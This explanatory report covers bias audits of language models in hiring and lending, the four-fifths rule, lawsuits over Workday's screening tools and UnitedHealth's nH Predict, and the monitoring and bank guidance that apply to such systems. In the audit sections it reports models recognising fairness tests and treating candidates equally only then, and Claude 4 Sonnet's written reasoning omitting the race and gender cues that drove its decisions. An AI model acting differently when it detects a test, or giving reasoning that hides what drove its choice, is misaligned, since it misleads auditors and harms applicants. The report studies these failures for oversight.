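Economists used name swaps to test human employers long before anyone used them to test language models. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers fictitious applications under names typical of different groups and count the replies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the best-known example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 study. In Boston and Chicago, applications with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later study sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. A more recent one, *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), covers 9,220 openings across the United States.

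Language models are easier to test than employers. A recruiter who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice, so researchers have to vary other details of the applications too and compare averages. A model can receive each version in a separate prompt, with no memory of the other, so only the name differs.

Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 such pairs each, with a job posting and an instruction to answer yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443:

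gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suspect that developers' attempts to remove bias caused it. The later results are consistent enough to be convincing, but one model is weak evidence about the earlier generation, and the experiment didn't test the cause.

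The gap also doesn't measure how many people a name affects. Llama-3.1-8B treated the two candidates differently in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, but most of those differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points. Priest's complaints experiment also found small gaps between groups even though individual decisions often changed with the name.

### Mortgage applications

In lending, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) found the traditional bias against Black applicants. The researchers took real American mortgage applications, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. On average, Black applicants needed a credit score about 52 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants to have the same chance of approval, and about 22 points higher to get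 the same interest rate.

The gap in approval rates was larger for riskier borrowers. With GPT-4 Turbo, the study's main model, it was 8.5 percentage points at average credit scores and 13.3 at low ones. Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI showed similar patterns. A lender wouldn't normally tell its model an applicant's race, but gaps also appeared when the only clue to race was a name or a city, so deleting the race field isn't enough to remove them.

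Bowen and colleagues could also compare the models' recommendations with repayment data, which hiring studies rarely can. In a separate set of approved loans, Black and white borrowers had similar delinquency rates. When the prompt included the borrower's actual race, the model still recommended higher rates for Black borrowers with the same credit risk. When the prompt left race out, that gap disappeared. The model therefore recommended higher rates because of race itself, not because race indicated a higher credit risk.

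An instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. The instruction may be unnecessary with a newer model. In Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment, Gemma-3-12B approved nearly the same share of applicants under white and Black names, even though its internal representations still distinguished them. That experiment used invented applications and signalled race only by name, so the improvement may be partly because the test was easier.

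### Why the audits disagree

A model can pass a name-swap test with one prompt and fail it with another. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no racial or gender bias when they used short hiring prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate. They then kept the instructions against bias and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 percentage points to 11. Across all the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates.

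Gaps of about the same size remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase about welcoming people from all backgrounds from the text taken from Meta's careers page. The answer format also mattered. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when given Meta's description and asked for a yes-or-no answer. Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but they came back when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. None of the written reasoning mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on them.

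The direction of a model's bias can depend on the question it is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 whether they would hire a candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what salary to offer. The models generally rated women as more qualified than men and hired them more often, but most offered women lower salaries. An employer that tested only the hiring decision would have missed this pay gap, which was under three cents on the dollar across all industries.

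The wording of a job advertisement can affect how models rate women and men for the job. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters rate how well a job suited a candidate. The models rated women lower than men when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and words such as "collaborative" partly reversed this. The prompts stated the candidate's gender, and a follow-up test identified that label as the main cause. Because the models were small, the result applies mostly to employers that run small models themselves.

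There is less evidence from outside the United States. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, with prompts in Japanese. Women's names raised scores by an average of 0.16 on a ten-point scale. The preference was strongest in GPT-4o and not significant in Llama 3.3 70B. Claude had converted the résumés from an existing dataset, so they differed from the originals more in language and format than in the careers they described. For India, Roy and colleagues cite one study in which models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, and another in which swapping names in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

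These studies differ in too many ways to tell how much of their disagreement comes from the country, the model or the prompt. Their results also differ on the remedy. A short instruction worked well for Bowen and colleagues, failed in Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts, and made no meaningful difference in Japan.

Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gender gap in Japan, although GPT-4o's content filter then blocked 42% of the prompts. Removing names is less reliable when the rest of the file reveals the group. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps on résumés that had no names but mentioned a historically Black college. They reduced every gap they found to below 2.5 points by neutralising the models' internal representations of race and gender, which is possible only with open weights.

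### When the test creates the effect

Part of what looks like bias can come from how researchers measure it. *AgentFairBench* has a model decide invented hiring, lending and medical triage cases, varying the name in each case to suggest a Black, Hispanic or white man or woman. Because scores vary even between identical runs, the researchers first compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two runs of the same case. The gap was 2.4 times as large, but six scores tend to spread more widely than two even when names have no effect.

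Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, explain why they withdrew that result. Six random numbers spread out more than two do. If scores vary in a bell curve with standard deviation σ and names have no effect at all, then:

expected spread of six scores = 2.53σ

expected difference between two scores = 1.13σ

ratio = 2.53 / 1.13 = 2.25 (before rounding)

Nearly all of the apparent bias was therefore noise. The revised analysis compares six scores with another six, and shuffles the group labels within each case to test whether the same groups consistently score higher. Of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, four showed a consistent group difference after correction for multiple tests. All four were in hiring, and in each, white men's names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The experiment used only five names per group, so a reaction to particular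 names could look like a reaction to a group.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used profiles from the same benchmark to test five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When they showed a model four identical applications under names from four racial groups, it ranked them as equal every time. It did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models identified it as a fairness test 89% of the time in both cases. A perfect result on identical applications is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats ordinary ones.

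Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by giving the four candidates different qualifications and rotating the names, so that each group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position in the list. The models then almost never identified the test's purpose. Across ratings, yes-or-no decisions and disguised rankings, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction.

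Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. Both effects are small, and the data can't establish which is really larger. For hiring, extra runs ruled out a penalty for Black names of more than about a twentieth of a place in a ranking of four. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to set such a limit.

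When the researchers reworded the instructions as a check, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. The schedule for that check had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, and once the groups had the same applications, the difference was 0.01. A validator who tests only a sample of cases should confirm that every group received the same cases. It also helps to plant a known bias in the results and see whether the analysis finds it. If the analysis misses the planted bias, finding no gap in the real results doesn't rule out bias.

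### The four-fifths rule

Employers usually monitor real selection decisions with a simpler measure, the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Group B | 250 | 120 | 48% |

adverse impact ratio = 48% / 60% = 0.80

The four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) generally treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The employer in the table just passes, but selecting one fewer person from Group B would lower the ratio to 0.79. The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, whose legal standing is now in doubt, but the ratio is still commonly used, including in laws that require bias audits.

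Random selection would pass a test that only compares groups' selection rates. If an employer with thousands of applicants selected 55% of them at random, each group's rate would be close to 55% and the ratio close to 1, but the employer would reject about 45% of its best candidates. In an audit of eight AI platforms, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) similarly found that several that seemed relatively unbiased couldn't distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Castleman and colleagues' unequal pairs would expose random selection, because it would pick the stronger candidate only half the time. An employer should therefore report the ratio together with a test of merit.

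With few applicants, the same lottery often fails the 0.80 threshold. If 20 men and 20 women each have an even chance of selection, the ratio falls below 0.80 about 46% of the time. One of Morla and colleagues' 34 combinations also fell below 0.80, with selection rates of 50.0% for white men's names and 64.6% for Black women's, a ratio of 0.77. This result came from only 24 invented profiles, and the researchers treat it as a reason to look further.

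The ratio is also a poor measure for name-swap tests. Suppose a system interviews 61% of candidates under one set of names and 50% under another, with identical résumés. The ratio is 0.82, which passes, even though changing only the names led to 11 fewer interviews per 100 applicants. At low selection rates, a small gap can fail. Rates of 4% and 3% differ by only one interview per 100 applicants but give a ratio of 0.75. For paired tests, the gap in percentage points and the number of changed decisions are more informative.

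### Constructed applicants and real ones

A name is an imperfect stand-in for a group because it also suggests social class and sometimes whether a person was born abroad. When Morla and colleagues asked two models about the names in their test, the models rated people with the Hispanic names as foreign-born in 70% and 100% of ratings, compared with at most 10% for the Black and white names. A gap for Hispanic names could therefore reflect perceived immigration status.

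The larger problem is that real groups of applicants differ in more than their names. Suppose a screener marks down every career break, and women in the pool have more of them. Swapping names on identical résumés would show no gap, because both versions have the same breaks, but the screener would still select fewer women. The gap would appear only in selection rates from real applicants, and the employer would then have to decide whether career breaks are relevant to the job. The ratio of selection rates between groups can also be low without any fault in the screener, for example if an advertisement attracts many unqualified applicants from one group.

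An employer also can't calculate an error rate from results on constructed pairs, because it doesn't know how many of its applicants differ by only one qualification, and most of them will have different strengths. It can test under conditions closer to its own by swapping names on résumés it has received and running them through its configured system, with the real job advertisement and company description in the prompt.

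## Evidence from systems in use: case reports, lawsuits, human review and monitoring

Tests on constructed applicants can expose a fault in a screener, but they can't show how many real people the fault affects. Measuring that requires evidence from systems in use, and the organisations that run those systems hold most of it. Outsiders depend on court files, counts of appeals and a few published case reports.

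### A language model that clears sanctions alerts

Banks cannot legally deal with people or companies under sanctions, so they compare the names of customers and payees with official lists. Conventional software does this by fuzzy matching, which flags two names if their spelling is close enough. Most alerts are false, and analysts have to clear them.

Arun Maheshwari's *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* (2026), published in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, is a rare account of how someone validated a language model for this work. It describes a real system that uses a language model to reduce the number of alerts. Maheshwari applies the usual banking headings of conceptual soundness, performance testing and interpretability. As evidence that the model's reasoning is reliable, Maheshwari proposes measuring how much its answers vary when the prompt changes,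 how stable they are, and how closely they match human judgement. Maheshwari concludes that the language model improved precision and made decisions easier to audit, and that a bank can manage such a model under its existing governance.

Higher precision means analysts spend less of their time on false matches, but it doesn't show that the system is safe. Suppose fuzzy matching raises 10,000 alerts, of which 20 are true matches, and the language model closes 9,000 of them, including one true match. Precision rises from 0.2% to 1.9% (19 of 1,000) and the analysts have a tenth of the work, but the bank is now dealing with someone under sanctions. A reviewer who rechecked 500 of the closed alerts at random would have only about a 6% chance of finding that match. The number of true matches closed is therefore the figure to look for in any report on alert reduction.

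Agreement with human judgement is better evidence here than in lending or hiring, because an analyst can usually establish the same day, from a date of birth or passport number, whether a customer is the person on the list.

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve experiment, compared four families of language models with a range of conventional fuzzy-matching algorithms on names and addresses. Averaged over realistic thresholds, the language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy-matching method and detected 11% more of the true matches. Smaller models from the same families did about as well. However, the language models were more than 10,000 times slower than fuzzy matching.

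Because language models are this slow, a bank would most naturally run fuzzy matching on every payment and send only the alerts to the language model. This arrangement reduces false alerts, but it can't recover true matches that fuzzy matching missed, and it can lose some that fuzzy matching caught. A validator therefore can't assume that the 11% gain in detection carries over to a system used this way.

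### How many organisations let a model decide

Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) refers to numerous surveys in which more than 80% of American employers, and virtually all Fortune 500 companies, use AI tools in hiring. These figures don't distinguish programs that rank applicants from those that schedule interviews, or language models from older software.

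A company that has bought a screening tool may not use it. Workday sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organisations, and each customer chooses whether to switch on its AI features. In a lawsuit described below, job applicants named roughly 600 employers that had rejected or ignored them. By Workday's count, 112 of those employers had enabled one of the disputed features. The employers aren't a random sample, and Workday benefits from a low count, but the figure suggests that customer numbers greatly overstate how widely employers use models to score applicants.

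Many banks use Copilot and similar productivity tools, which don't decide who gets a loan. A more useful survey would ask whether a language model scores individual cases, and whether anyone reads the cases that get low scores.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over AI hiring tools began in February 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had been rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software. According to Dayton's BIN 1340, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs see as a sign that no person had read the application. The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but the case continues on a theory of disparate impact, under which a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group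 more than others.

It isn't clear that a language model is involved. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) says that one disputed feature, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the application and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. That description would fit a small purpose-built text classifier as well as a prompted language model. The claims also go back to September 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's annual review, notes that for most of one opinion the court refers to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it.

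The court in *Mobley v. Workday* has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In May 2025 it allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants over 40, a step that required little more than plausible allegations. More than 15,000 have since joined. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July 2026 the judge refused Workday an early appeal over whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the group of applicants over 40. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

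Workday states publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The plaintiffs suing Workday asked for the test data, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand it over. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet didn't waive the privilege. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend that other companies put their bias testing under legal counsel too.

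The advice conflicts with the purpose of validation, though it may be sensible for a company that expects to be sued. Workday told the court that it restricted the data, code and results to people who needed them for legal advice. Effective challenge depends on findings reaching people who can change the model. An employer deciding whether to turn on the feature also has no reason to give weight to a test whose results it can't see.

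The same magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to demand it from them. Measuring adverse impact takes both the software, which Workday has, and the records of who applied and who got an interview, which the employers have. Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data from discovery (the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other) doesn't include it. Workday also argues that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

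Each side also relies on lists of rejections, which are poor evidence because a long run of rejections can happen without bias. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say the company's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would still get no offers. Weaker candidates would get none much more often.

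Workday's counterargument has a similar flaw, because it relies on the experience of people who are in the lawsuit because employers turned them down. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had enabled the features. That can't show whether the features made rejection more likely. It would be more informative to compare interview rates for older and younger applicants at the same employers, before and after each one switched a feature on.

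### Lawsuits over denied health care

In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, an American insurer, over a program called nH Predict. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle at 91. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care.

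nH Predict, which UnitedHealth began using in July 2019, compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it is a language model.

UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict program decides who gets care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 1,500 care coordinators, usually nurses or therapists, who review patients' continuing stays and can approve more care. Only physicians can refuse it, and the company maintains that they don't rely on nH Predict. But it acknowledges that coordinators use the forecasts to help set each patient's review dates, so by its own account the program influences when someone considers whether care should end.

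The legal question is narrower than the public argument. Most of the claims failed because federal Medicare law overrides them, and the remaining ones are about a contract. The court has to determine whether clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, as the insurer promised in its documents. A ruling for either side would not settle whether the forecasts were accurate.

The plaintiffs will still learn more about oversight than those in the Workday case. A magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' judgement (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The order also covers the work of the company's internal AI Review Board. It excludes the program's data, rules and source code, so the plaintiffs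 can't rerun the program on their own cases.

The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the insurer began using naviHealth, the company that runs nH Predict. This doesn't show how much the program contributed, because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and software at the same time. The increase could have come from the software's forecasts, from new reviewers with new instructions, or both.

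Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If staff end stays to match a forecast, the forecast will look extremely accurate in a back-test. Suppose a patient needs 30 days, the program predicts 19 and the insurer stops paying on day 19. The records then show a correct prediction. A validator would have to use cases decided without the forecast, or look at what happened later, such as whether patients returned to hospital.

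The Minnesota court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar class action. Cigna is being sued over a different system, PxDx, which according to the complaint let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second.

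### What appeals reveal about errors

Press reports often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. As Potter explains, the figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the figure describes a tiny and unusual group.

Appeals can put limits on the error rate if one assumes that they reach the right answer. The lowest possible rate treats every denial that nobody appealed as correct, and the highest treats all of them as wrong:

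lowest = share appealed × share of appeals that succeed

highest = 1 − share appealed × share of appeals that fail

Potter also gives figures for all Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits. In 2023 they denied 3.2 million requests to approve care. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

| | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
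|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage denials, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |

The first row rules out almost nothing. The second is more useful because it means at least one denial in ten was wrong, whether a person or a program made it. The true rates probably lie well inside these limits. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate of appeals probably overstates the errors among all denials. And some appeals succeed because the doctor sends documents that the first reviewer never had.

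Online platforms publish similar figures about automated moderation, some because the law requires it, and readers can misinterpret them in the same way. Suppose a platform's software removes a million posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and moderators restore 15,000. The platform can truthfully report that it reversed 1.5% of removals, although 30% of the appeals succeeded. If a random sample of the other 950,000 removals then showed that 10% were wrong, the total would be about 110,000 wrongful removals, or 11%. Many users never appeal because they don't notice the removal, don't care enough or don't expect to win.

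Reversals also cover only one kind of error. Someone whose abusive post stays up has no reason to appeal, and neither does a patient whose insurer wrongly approved treatment. A platform that loosened its classifier until it removed almost nothing would report very few reversals. An organisation can use appeal counts to spot problems, but it needs a random sample of all decisions to estimate its error rate.

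### Whether a human reviewer makes the system safe

Workday and UnitedHealth both argue that people, not software, make the final decisions. That may settle who is legally responsible, but human review protects applicants and patients only as far as reviewers notice bad recommendations.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers absorb a model's bias instead of correcting it. Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues found in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) that biased hiring recommendations from language models changed the decisions of the people who received them. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) examines how recruiters who use generative AI can misjudge the amount of control they have. A recruiter who believes the choice was their own will report that human review is working.

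Reviewers find errors harder to catch when errors are rare, as airport screeners do in the studies that Breeden cites. Reviewers can therefore become less effective as the model improves.

Reviewers also introduce errors. Suppose 500 of a model's 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch half of those but overturn 2% of the 9,500 right ones.

errors after review = 250 missed + 190 wrongly overturned = 440

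The reviewers read 10,000 files and reduced errors from 500 to 440. If they had caught only a third of the wrong recommendations while overturning the same number of correct ones, errors would have risen to about 523, and the organisation would have done better without them. An employer or insurer that describes human review as a safeguard should know how often its reviewers catch wrong recommendations and how often they overturn correct ones, but few seem to measure either.

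If reviewers overturn only 1% of a model's recommendations, the model may be excellent or the reviewers may be approving whatever they see. An organisation can find out by planting cases with known answers in the ordinary queue, including some with a wrong recommendation attached, and counting how many of the wrong recommendations reviewers catch. If they catch 60 of 100, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Reviewers should know that the organisation plants cases but not which ones. It should plant only a few at a time, because the test is meant to measure how well reviewers catch errors when errors are rare.

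Reviewers' working conditions affect human review at least as much as their attention does. A doctor who signs one denial a second, as the complaint against Cigna alleges, hasn't read them. A coordinator who risks discipline for departing from a model's forecast has a personal reason to agree with it. Validators should therefore record how many cases reviewers handle, how long they spend on each one, and what happens to those who often disagree with the model.

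### How many cases monitoring needs

Once a system is in use, the operator wants to know quickly if it starts to miss more of the cases it should catch. Suppose an insurer's fraud classifier had a sensitivity of 95% at validation, and the insurer wants to notice if this falls to 90%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of known frauds it needs is:

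n = (1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10))² / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 185

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. Among 185 frauds, the classifier would miss about nine if nothing had changed and 18 or 19 if sensitivity had fallen to 90%. With far fewer frauds, chance could easily produce a drop in sensitivity that large.

The insurer doesn't know in advance which claims are fraudulent, so it has to find those 185 by investigating claims at random. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, it would need to investigate about 185 / 0.02 = 9,250. At 500 random claims a month, that would take more than 18 months, and by then its supplier may have replaced the model.

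Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the original 95% is exact. If that figure also came from a sample, the insurer would need about 435 frauds from each period, which means randomly sampling nearly 22,000 claims each time. Smaller changes are even harder to detect. The fraud team may also miss some of the frauds it investigates.

Reviewing only the claims that the classifier flagged reveals nothing about the frauds it missed, although it saves money because investigators read those claims anyway. The table shows three possible months with 10,000 claims each, in which the classifier wrongly flags 5% of honest claims.

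| | Frauds | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 200 | 190 | 490 | 10 |
| Sensitivity falls to 90% | 200 | 180 | 490 | 20 |
| Fewer customers commit fraud | 189 | 180 | 491 | 9 |

The investigators see only the two middle columns. In both the second and third months, they find 180 frauds among about 670 flagged claims, so the months look the same to them. But in one month the classifier has started to miss twice as many frauds, while in the other it works as well as before and there is less fraud. Precision also barely changes, from 28% in the normal month to 27% in both of the others.

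The insurer can find more missed fraud with the same number of investigations by taking more of its sample of passed claims from just below the threshold, where misses are probably most common. It then has to weight the results. If it investigates half of the claims in that band and one in 20 of the rest, each fraud found in the band counts as two and each fraud found elsewhere counts as 20. The insurer shouldn't skip the lowest scores altogether, because a new type of fraud that the model doesn't detect may get those scores.

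Some checks, such as tracking the approval rate, need no investigation. If a lender normally approves 30% of applicants, about 1,900 new decisions are enough to detect a rise to 33% with the same power and risk of a false alarm. A busy lender could notice that within days. But approvals might rise because the model has changed or because better applicants have started to apply, and the approval rate alone can't show which.

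Regularly rerunning a fixed set of test files can reveal a supplier's unannounced update, and it also helps to separate those explanations. If decisions on these files shift by more than the usual variation between reruns, the configured system has changed. Reruns won't detect a change in how people commit fraud, because the files contain only old frauds that somebody caught.

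## How bank supervisors and lending law have responded

No federal banking rule specifies how an American bank must validate a language-model classifier. In April 2026, a new version of the model-risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011 took effect, and it excludes generative AI. In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework that covers generative AI but imposes no duties on banks. Lending law is older and stricter. A lender that refuses someone credit must tell them the real reasons, whatever software it used.

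### From SR 11-7 to the 2026 guidance

Bankers usually call the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column, traces it to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress, and too few independent reviewers had challenged those models. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, and regulators later added an examiners' handbook and a statement on systems that detect money laundering.

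SR 11-7 was formally only advice, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule, according to the same column. In 2025 the OCC felt it necessary to tell small banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the earlier guidance with new guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). The OCC also withdrew its handbook booklet and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, the document most relevant to loan classifiers.

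| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates | The same, but only if the method is complex |
| Which banks | Banks generally, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| If a bank doesn't follow it | Examiners could criticise the bank | No criticism for that alone |
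| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the narrower definition of a model among the main changes. The new definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

The Federal Reserve and OCC still include conceptual soundness, outcome analysis and monitoring in model validation. The most useful change for anyone validating a language model is to the review of conceptual soundness. The agencies now accept that reviewing a model's theory may be impractical, and that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may work better. A validator could therefore use feature attributions and a challenger model where a scorecard reviewer would have examined the formula. Both are weaker evidence than a readable formula, because attributions depend on how the validator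 calculates them and two models can share the same mistakes.

Banks still normally validate a model before first using it, but the agencies accept that an urgent business need may require a bank to use the model sooner, with tighter limits or closer monitoring. Open Banker, a newsletter on financial policy, interprets this as permission for a "minimum viable validation" when a model deteriorates quickly, and as a reason to keep several challenger models running. A bank would be in a similar position if its supplier retired a language model at short notice.

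The agencies also ask banks to consider risk both in individual models and across them, including the risk from relying on common data or methods. If a bank used one supplier's language model to screen loans, clear fraud alerts and sort complaints, a single faulty update could affect all three.

Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can act on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. For example, an examiner couldn't fault a bank merely for skipping a back-test unless the untested model then approved many bad loans.

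### Whether a one-word answer counts as generative AI

In a footnote to the definition of a model, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving." (Agentic AI can take actions by itself, such as moving money.) The agencies define neither term, and they keep non-generative, non-agentic AI in scope.

Suppose a bank prompts a general-purpose language model with a loan application and accepts only three answers: approve, reject or refer. The model generates text, but only a single word, which the bank uses exactly as it would use a scorecard's output. The bank can read the exclusion as applying to the technology, in which case this system is excluded, or as depending on the system's function, in which case it may not be.

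Open Banker takes the functional view, describing the exclusion as covering generative and agentic AI "that do not produce quantitative estimates". On that reading, the guidance still applies to a language model that returns a probability of default. The technological reading is closer to the text, because the footnote doesn't contain those words and excludes generative models without any condition on their output. The reason given for the exclusion, that the technology is evolving quickly, also applies to language models that give short answers.

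The functional reading fits the rest of the guidance better, because the agencies base the amount of scrutiny on what a model is for and how much business depends on it. But this reading has an awkward consequence too, because a bank could move the same system in or out of scope by changing the answer format. A system must produce quantitative estimates to count as a model, and a default probability of 0.12 is clearly one, while the word "reject" arguably isn't. A supervisor could reply that a language model arrives at the word by applying a threshold to a probability.

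A fine-tuned BERT classifier raises none of these problems. It reads the same application and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Because it writes no text, it is non-generative AI, and the guidance covers it.

| System | Excluded if technology decides | Covered if function decides |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the application form | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuned BERT that returns a default probability | No | Yes |
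| Prompted language model that states a default probability | Yes | Yes |
| Prompted language model that answers "approve" or "reject" | Yes | Unclear |
| Language model refitted to output only a probability | Unclear | Yes |
| Jev, which returns probabilities and writes no text | Unclear | Yes |

Under the technological reading, the guidance applies where it is least needed. It covers the BERT classifier, whose weights the bank can freeze and whose labelled examples it can inspect, but not the prompted model, whose training data are unknown and whose supplier may replace it. The last two rows show that it is also hard to tell which models are generative. A developer can take a generative model, remove the part that produces text and train a layer that outputs one number. Whether the result is still generative depends on whether "generative" describes how a model was first built or what it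 does now.

A system that combines a language model with a conventional model may be only partly in scope. If a language model extracts facts from an applicant's letter and a logistic regression scores them, the regression is clearly in scope. The agencies treat critically assessing the quality and relevance of inputs as part of testing, so the bank would have good reason to check the extracted facts even if the language model is excluded.

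Whether the guidance covers language-model classifiers matters less than it may seem, because the guidance is unenforceable either way and the footnote leaves banks to work out suitable controls for excluded tools through their own risk management. A bank can still apply the ordinary model guidance to a language-model classifier, and doing so is sensible if the classifier is used to refuse loans.

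### For and against leaving generative AI out

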